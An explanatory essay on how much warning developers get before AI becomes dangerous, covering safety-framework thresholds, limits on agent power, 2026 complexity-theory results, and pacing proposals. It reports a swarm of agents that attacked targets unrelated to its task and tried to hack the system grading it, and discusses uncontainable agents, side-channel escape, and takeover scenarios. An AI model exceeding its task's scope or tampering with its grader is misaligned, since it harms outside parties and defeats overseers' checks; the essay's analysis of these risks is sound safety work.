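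Google relies more on acting early. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the dangerous levels and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches those levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of an earlier version, a model's first external deployment or a meaningful jump in its capability triggers an assessment. Testing again after a jump is sensible, but somebody has to notice the jump first. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for depending on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

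Anthropic's levels include the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to automate the work of large research teams. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a level. For AI research, Anthropic therefore also watches the speed of progress. It counts the level as reached if it sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate must be one without much contribution from AI, and the comparison also takes into account the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models.

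Anthropic explains doubling with an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, because the company would make two years' progress in one.

The same figures show how a buffer can fail. Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at a certain level of effective compute, and sets the alert at a fifth of that level. The developer tests every six months. Once it finds that a model has passed the alert, it needs two months to confirm the result and put stronger safeguards in place, while development continues. In the worst case, a model is just below the alert at one test, so the developer takes no action until the next.

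| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests (six months) | 3 times | 9 times |
| Growth during the response (two months) | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Total growth before the safeguards are ready | 4.3 times | 18.7 times |
| Outcome with a fivefold buffer | in time | too late |

The buffer is just large enough at the normal rate, but at the faster rate the model becomes dangerous about four and a half months after the first test, before the developer has run the second. Growth is smooth in both cases. The buffer fails in the second because the developer sized it for the normal rate.

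A company could choose a larger buffer of about 19-fold, which would be enough for the faster rate. But if progress then stayed at the normal rate, the alert would come up to 16 months before the model became dangerous. A company that had to delay its products for most of that time would be under pressure to shrink the buffer.

A better remedy is to test after a set amount of growth instead of a set time. If the developer tests each time effective compute triples, the tests come every six months at the normal rate and every three months at the faster one. But people's response time does not shrink when the model improves faster. If the response takes two months, effective compute at the faster rate grows 6.2-fold between one test and the end of the response to the next, which still exceeds a fivefold buffer.

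The example also assumes, optimistically, that the developer knows where the danger begins. If a model becomes dangerous at half the expected level, the buffer is only a factor of two and a half, and the normal threefold growth between tests exceeds it. Effective compute also does not capture every capability gain. A new tool or a better way of using an existing model might make it more dangerous without further training, and a test schedule based on training would not trigger a new test.

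### After the alert

OpenAI applied a capability threshold in August 2026, when it was unsure how capable Astra was at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had decided "last night", after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused some work, tightened security and extended automated monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. OpenAI decided quickly and did not wait for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level.

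But the warning came late. In June 2025, OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards for biology while its models were still approaching the High level. With Astra, it announced stronger safeguards when the model might already have reached the Critical level for hacking, though it had rated no previous model above High. If Astra had reached it, there was no buffer left. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had earlier criticized OpenAI for not working out what it would do about Critical capabilities, so the company may also have had to decide part of its response after the alert. It helped that Astra was still unreleased, but the Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company.

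Buffers also depend on what a company has promised to do when a model uses them up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's 2023 commitment not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes one aim of such policies as making companies hurry to prepare safeguards. If a company has said that training a certain kind of model without certain safeguards is unsafe, its staff have a strong reason to get them ready.

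On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. It publishes safety goals and reports on the overall risk from its models, which it aims to have outsiders review.

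Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would make the world less safe, but its argument is about the total risk from all developers, while a buffer has to work for each model. If a developer tests after every threefold increase and stops when it gets an alert, its model never uses more than three-fifths of a fivefold buffer, however fast progress has become. If the developer keeps going while it prepares the safeguards, the buffer protects people only as long as progress is slow enough for the safeguards to be ready in time.

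## The view that the outside world limits power, and how firm the limits are

Even if a model improves too fast for its developer's buffer, it may not be able to do great harm straight away, because experiments take time, information is incomplete and people have plans of their own. Those who hold this view expect these obstacles to cap an agent's power, or at least to lengthen the warning time.

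Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the obstacles in an essay about the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so a cleverer researcher cannot finish an experiment on them much sooner. Sometimes the necessary data does not exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow down anything new. Physical laws make some things impossible. Despite these obstacles, Amodei expected AI to speed up biomedical research about tenfold, fitting a century of progress into about a decade.

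Suppose a project takes 60 days of thinking and four ten-day experiments, or 100 days in all. If an AI did the thinking instantly, the project would still take 40 days. A developer who knew that the AI needed those experiments before it could do harm could count on at least 40 days of warning, however intelligent the AI became.

But the bound falls to ten days if the agent can run the four experiments side by side, and disappears if it can work out the answers from published data. The developer therefore has to know that the slow steps are necessary, as well as how long they take. Amodei himself expects intelligence to eventually find ways around most of the obstacles, except physical law. He notes that the biggest advances in biology came from a few general tools for measuring and changing living things, which let biologists overcome missing data and complexity. One reader of the essay doubted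 that anybody could confidently rule out such a shortcut, given how much more thought AI could put into looking for one.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Power also depends on money, access and permission, so a model can become more capable without becoming more powerful.

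They also expect AI to spread slowly. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. A model that does well on tests may still be far from useful at work. Narayanan's example is that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering its questions.

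*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The three stages describe how long a technology takes to change an economy, but an agent can do harm without being widely adopted. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was unreleased, so it was still at the invention stage.

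The distinction between capability and power is more useful for safety than the slow pace of adoption. A developer can often limit what a very capable model can do by withholding money and network access, as long as the model cannot get them some other way.

### Forecasting a chaotic world

Chaos provides a limit that people can calculate. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast multiplies by *g* every day, then

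error after *t* days = initial error × *g*^*t*.

Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and that the forecast is useless once it is 5°C out. The first measurements then have to be at least this accurate:

| Length of useful forecast | Largest initial error |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.005°C |
| 11 days | 0.0024°C |
| 20 days | 0.000005°C |
| 30 days | 0.000000005°C |

Each extra day of forecasting requires measurements twice as precise, so every additional ten days requires instruments a thousand times better. Real weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than guessing from past records for the same place.

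Physics also limits how small the initial error can be. If a ball bounces between round pins and each bounce multiplies the error in its position by ten, an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to a centimetre after eight bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the ball's position and speed perfectly, so even an AI with unlimited intelligence could not forecast the hundredth bounce.

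People may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. If chaos does affect the whole brain, even a very capable agent might be unable to forecast how a person will respond, which would make long-term manipulation harder. But people manipulate one another without forecasting each other's thoughts.

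The main objection is that an agent can often steer a system it cannot forecast. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it within reach of the flippers. In the temperature example, suppose an agent could measure the error each morning and push it back to 0.005°C. The error would double to 0.01°C by the next morning and never get larger. With the precision needed for a ten-day forecast, the agent could then keep control for as long as it continued to measure and correct the error.

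Steering also has limits. The agent needs a way to act on the system, and its influence is gone ten days after it loses contact. Other people can notice its small pushes and correct for them, or make their decisions using random numbers that the agent can neither see nor influence. Chaos therefore limits an agent that has to plan once and then leave the world alone much more than one that can keep watching and acting. Even an AI that only answers questions could avoid the problem by suggesting plans that do not depend on anything unpredictable, just as people who cannot forecast rain can still put roofs on their houses.

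### Strategies nobody has thought of

The outside world can also make an agent harder to limit, because it offers so many ways to reach a goal. Alignment researchers call a domain *rich*, relative to human intelligence, if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to search through all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not make it easy to prove that some outcome is impossible.

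Tic-tac-toe on paper is simple enough that people can learn to play it perfectly, and even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who has. But a real game happens in the physical world, where a player who wanted to win badly enough could distract the opponent, bribe the referee or cheat while nobody was looking. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical machine that uses its own circuits as a radio, reaches the Internet and pays a bystander to punch the human player.

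An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. This often happens because the agent is more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could play chess at least as well as it did. But a less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly, as in many stories of AI programs doing something surprising.

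In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They might think of bringing in cold water from a river, and would understand the idea if somebody else suggested it. But they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because they would not know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it, or that electricity can drive the compressor. If they had tried to list every way of cooling a house and rule each one out, their list would have seemed complete to them even though it omitted air conditioning.

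How often an advanced agent would be in this position is a matter of judgment. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Yudkowsky's arguments on both sides. On one side, some domains are complicated and poorly understood. People keep finding surprising ways to influence the human mind, so there are probably more to find. Past experience also suggests caution, since people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws of nature.

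People do, however, know some domains very well. Chemists understand why ordinary chemical reactions cannot turn lead into gold. Reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but do not change the nuclei, and the nucleus determines which element an atom is. Even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should therefore fail to make gold from lead this way. The second argument for limits uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why none of them has reached us.

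Yudkowsky calls the Fermi argument weak evidence, because there may be no other civilisations nearby. It also sets a limit only on the most extreme powers. The chemistry argument is much stronger, but it rules out only one way of reaching a goal. Chemical reactions can't turn lead into gold, but physicists have done it in tiny amounts with particle accelerators, and an agent that wanted gold could more easily buy it.

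Yampolskiy gives a short proof that nobody can predict everything a more intelligent system will decide. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. The proof rules out predicting every decision exactly, but many other predictions remain possible. For example, someone who cannot guess Deep Blue's next chess move can still predict that it will beat them.

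He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who both argue that some predictions about a world with very powerful AI would still be reliable. Nielsen suggests starting from what the laws of physics exclude. Bostrom's example is that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The speed of light is an upper bound, but an agent limited by it would still be powerful enough to do any harm that people worry about.

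### A theorem about containment

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no method can reliably keep a superintelligence from doing harm. Their argument builds on the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

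The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether running a program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can work this out for every T, the checker cannot exist.

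The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that has to be right about *every* program. People can still find out whether some particular programs are harmful, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. A developer also does not need a checker that approves everything harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. A guard that ran only programs that had been proved harmless would fail this definition, because it would block many harmless ones, but it would still keep people safe.

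Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparison with *busy beavers* illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all simple programs with a given number of internal states. No general procedure can decide whether any given program is a busy beaver. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 programs with five states were still unsettled. In 2024 a group of mathematicians and programmers settled the remaining cases one by one and showed that the program that had held the record since 1989 is the five-state busy beaver.

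The general limit does apply to some particular machines. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports a proof that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot determine the busy beaver value for 230 states. The method of settling every case therefore fails somewhere between five states and 230. An AI model is far more complicated than machines of either size, but complexity alone does not make a program's behaviour undecidable. For example, a typical language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each word, so we can know that it will finish the word without solving the halting problem.

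Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers already prove the correctness of some safety-critical programs, such as those that schedule trains, but only for restricted kinds of program and input. They think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because its usefulness would depend on taking in the state of the world and working on problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but the theorem does not establish this argument about engineering and usefulness. In practice the greater difficulty is that nobody can define "harm to humans" precisely or predict how the world will react to what a program does.

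The theorem limits people's ability to check an agent. It also applies to the agent, which cannot solve the halting problem for every program either, but it is hard to think of a harmful plan that would require doing so.

### How firm each kind of limit is

Obstacles to an agent's power differ in what it would take to remove them:

| Kind of limit | Example | What would overturn it | How an agent might avoid it |
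|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Signals cannot travel faster than light | New physics | Do something that needs no faster signal |
| Proved theorem | No program solves the halting problem for every program | An error in the proof | Solve only the cases it needs |
| Unproved conjecture | Breaking a certain cipher would take millions of years | A better algorithm | Steal the key |
| Practical friction | A drug trial takes years | New tools, money or persuasion | Skip the trial |

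The firmest limits are often the least useful for a safety plan. An agent would need at least 0.07 seconds to send a copy of itself to the far side of the Earth, because physical law prevents any signal from getting there faster. That limit is about as certain as anything in science, but the delay is far too short to help anyone. Friction can cause delays of weeks or years, but it depends on what people do and what tools exist.

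Conjectures about what computers cannot do fall between these two. Experts may believe such conjectures for decades, and many security systems depend on them. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems tested several of these conjectures at once.

### The conjectures that fell in 2026

One of them concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps, or 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better methods had cut this to roughly 1.307^*n*, or about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks open problems, still listed this as the record on 10 August 2026.

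In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In effect, under ETH people may keep lowering the base, from 2 to 1.307 and further, but never below some fixed number greater than 1, so every method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that no such limit exists. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. So for at least ten days, anyone outside Anthropic who relied on ETH was relying on a limit that a model had already disproved.

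Two related conjectures were disproved three weeks earlier. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. Experts had believed that the simple methods, which take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, were essentially the best possible. On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Williams posted methods, built on a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps.

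The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing all three conjectures about two years before. He published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), when they were already out of date. His main evidence was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. He had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some puzzles with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every puzzle with easily checked answers, which he found hard to believe. No comparable theorem supported the other three conjectures. P ≠ NP is still open, and Aaronson takes its absence from OpenAI's results as a sign that it is very hard.

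Some researchers had relied on a weaker, safer conjecture, that at least one of three claims was true: the one about 3SUM, the one about shortest paths, or a stronger version of ETH. Experts in three separate fields had failed to refute them, and it seemed unlikely that all three groups had missed something. If each claim had independently had a one in ten chance of being false, the chance of all three being false would have been one in a thousand. All three were refuted in the same month. The failed attempts had something in common, since human mathematicians had made nearly all of them, and an AI then tried all three problems at about the same time.

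Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, discussed several such assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. His estimate held for ten years, but a safety plan that treated it as a guarantee would have failed in the eleventh.

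Of the assumptions Fortnow named, the strong form of ETH has been disproved, but OpenAI's model proved another, the Unique Games Conjecture, in the autumn of 2026. The conjecture concerns problems for which even finding an approximate answer is hard. Gasarch had believed it as well, and scores himself one out of four. This sample is too small, and too skewed toward newsworthy results, to give a general failure rate. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and the model solved roughly 10%, in some cases by confirming what people already thought.

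The reverse mistake is to trust a limit because somebody has published a proof of it. One article claimed to prove an even stronger limit on solving SAT than ETH. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. The refutation of ETH has since shown that the article's conclusion was also false. Someone arguing for an upper bound on an agent's power could easily make a similar unwarranted assumption about all the agent's possible strategies.

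### What a faster method changes in practice

The new methods have not made real puzzles faster to solve. The refutation of ETH provides a "2^*o*(*n*)" algorithm, whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows, but the puzzle may have to be enormous before that fraction is small.

In OpenAI's result, the exponent is at most a constant times

*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*).

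Suppose the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. With 65,536 variables, or 2¹⁶, log *n* is 16 and log log *n* is 4, so the fraction is 4 ÷ √16 = 1 and the bound is no better than trying every choice. With 2²⁵⁶ variables, the fraction is 8 ÷ √256, or a half. The old record of 1.307^*n* corresponds to a fraction of 0.386, and the new formula improves on it only above about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

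The actual algorithm is worse than that. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from OpenAI's choice of parameters that the algorithm's best version tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so it offers no advantage on any puzzle that fits into a computer's memory. The 3SUM result is similarly modest. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than *n*², so the new method would save only about 1% of the time even if each of its steps were as fast as a step of the old one.

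The refutation also does not lead to faster methods for every hard problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it gives no faster method for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Programmers can rewrite that problem as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle has so many more variables than there are cities that the saving disappears. If 100 cities turned into 10,000 variables, for instance, a method that cut the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables would still take 2^1,000 steps, while the best direct method takes roughly 2^100. Researchers had also used ETH to show that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, but the problems may still be hard.

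ETH never ruled out solving SAT in practice. It concerned the hardest puzzles of each size, and programs called SAT solvers have long handled many large puzzles from industry. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the standard technique those programs use. The refutation therefore matters for safety mainly as evidence about how much to trust such limits. It removed a limit that experts had trusted for 27 years, but it did not make any agent noticeably more powerful. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the mathematical results that OpenAI had released earlier in October, but he expected some of the ideas behind them to become useful once people understood them.

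### Weaknesses in cryptography

An agent could gain much more power if a conjecture in cryptography turned out to be wrong. Encryption protects passwords, bank transfers and the files that contain AI models, and it usually relies on nobody knowing a fast way to solve some mathematical problem.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

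Nobody outside a small group can judge how serious the weaknesses are, so they are not evidence that an agent could now read encrypted traffic. They do show how an estimate of an agent's maximum power can be wrong without anyone noticing. The ciphers did not change in 2026, so an agent capable of finding the flaws could have used them before then. A developer who had listed "cannot break standard encryption" among the agent's limits would have been relying on the agent not knowing about the flaws.

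In this case the developers found the weaknesses first, which gave them time to act. The US government has called for a faster move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The newer standards also depend on problems that are believed to be hard but have not been proven so. A proof that such a system withstands every fast attack would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. Cryptographers therefore trust a system after many people have tried to break it and failed, and AI has just made such attempts much more thorough.

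### Proved limits and other routes to a goal

AI systems also proved new limits in 2026. One concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. In October OpenAI released a method with an exponent of essentially 2.25, which Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In November it released a proof that no method can do better. The experts were wrong in this case too, but in the opposite direction, since they had expected a lower limit.

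Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, takes 10¹² steps by the schoolbook method and 10⁹ with an exponent of 2.25. It would take 10⁸ if the exponent were 2. No AI, however intelligent, will ever find an exact general method that closes this gap as the tables grow.

But an agent that wanted the result ten times sooner could use ten times as many chips. It could accept an approximate answer, or take advantage of the fact that many tables are mostly zeros. It could also design an AI model that needs fewer multiplications. The theorem covers the exact multiplication of arbitrary tables, and an agent's goal will rarely require that.

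The other new limit is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November. It concerns the *permanent* of a table, a certain sum of products of its entries. The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent for every table of a given size grows faster than any fixed power of that size. It doesn't rule out other methods, such as approximation. When no entry is negative, fast randomised methods can approximate the permanent as closely as anyone wants.

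Mathematics offers a larger example of reaching a goal by another route. If P equalled NP, computers could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. Most experts think P ≠ NP, which would mean that no fast method finds such proofs in every case. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was still a long way from filling in the missing details of one of his own proofs. By October 2026 AI models were finding proofs of major open problems themselves. They didn't need a method that works for every theorem, because they only had to succeed on the ones they were given. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they cannot already do by other means.

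Codes, too, are only a partial exception, because a cipher limits an agent's power only if the agent has no way around it. An agent that could not break the cipher might steal the key, find an unencrypted copy of the file, or persuade an employee to open it.

Developers can try to arrange this by giving the agent very few options. Suppose an AI on an isolated computer could send out only mathematical proofs, and a separate program checked them and showed people only a "yes" or "no". The AI would have far fewer ways to influence anyone than an agent with an email account. Its developers would still have to show that it had no other way to affect the outside world, such as the radio signals in the tic-tac-toe example, but their claim would cover only one computer and one channel. For an agent that runs a company's software or negotiates with its suppliers, the same claim would have to cover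 everything those systems and people could do for it.

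## The view that uncertainty is a reason to slow down or stop

Companies choose how fast to build more capable agents, as well as how closely to confine them. If nobody can say how much warning there will be, companies could improve their models more slowly, or stop before reaching the point where responding too late could cause irreparable harm. In the autumn of 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress, and critics replied that only stopping would be enough.

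### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve AI slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, which he calls pacing. Companies would still train new models, but they would take the time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Two things had convinced Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The breach did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able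 to take over the whole Internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By his account, people were safe mainly because the agents were too weak, which is the situation the Omni Test tells designers to avoid.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
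- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

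### The 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to produce more capable AI). Under the proposed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment.

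The 14-day wait guarantees some time to examine a new model before it helps to build its successor, so a team that needed ten days to do this and decide how to respond could finish. But the rule restricts only that use, and the model could still attack outside systems during the wait while its developer tested it or used it for other work.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. If all progress halts during each wait, the total delay is

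6 generations × 14 days = 84 days.

Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic, and says six generations may be a gross overestimate. With three generations the delay would be 42 days.

Research would continue during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a company could keep using its best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They calculated the effect of the wait with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, published the group's own estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

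| Estimate | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six generations, no progress during waits (Häggström's assumptions) | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | about 3.5 to 5 months |

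Only the calculation in which research stops comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The other three rows all depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are less independent than they look, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. He still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it would give companies useful practice. His group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he suspects this is slightly too low.

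### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that would stay in place until people had learned something specific, unlike a waiting period, which expires on a fixed date. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he had already written in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

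Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −log *p*.

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one half. A lower loss means better predictions.

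Companies would agree on a level of loss, along with other measurements, and commit not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data, but he does not know what they will be and says developers may not yet be testing for them.

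This approach suits someone who doubts that tests will reveal every danger, because a company can stop at a given loss without knowing which ability would do the harm. But the company needs to stop promptly, because loss is now falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits trends to OpenAI's data. On those trends, a 0.02 fall in loss took about eleven months at the 2022–2025 rate and takes about seven weeks at the rate since early 2026.

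Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems or writing code that works. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

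Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks they could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but because it would assign Z zero probability, a single Z in the test data would make its loss infinite. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

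Even honest companies would have to agree on how to count tokens, because a model's loss per token depends on how it splits text. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models each have a total loss of 12 on a passage, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI staff quickly replied that such differences are easy to correct for.

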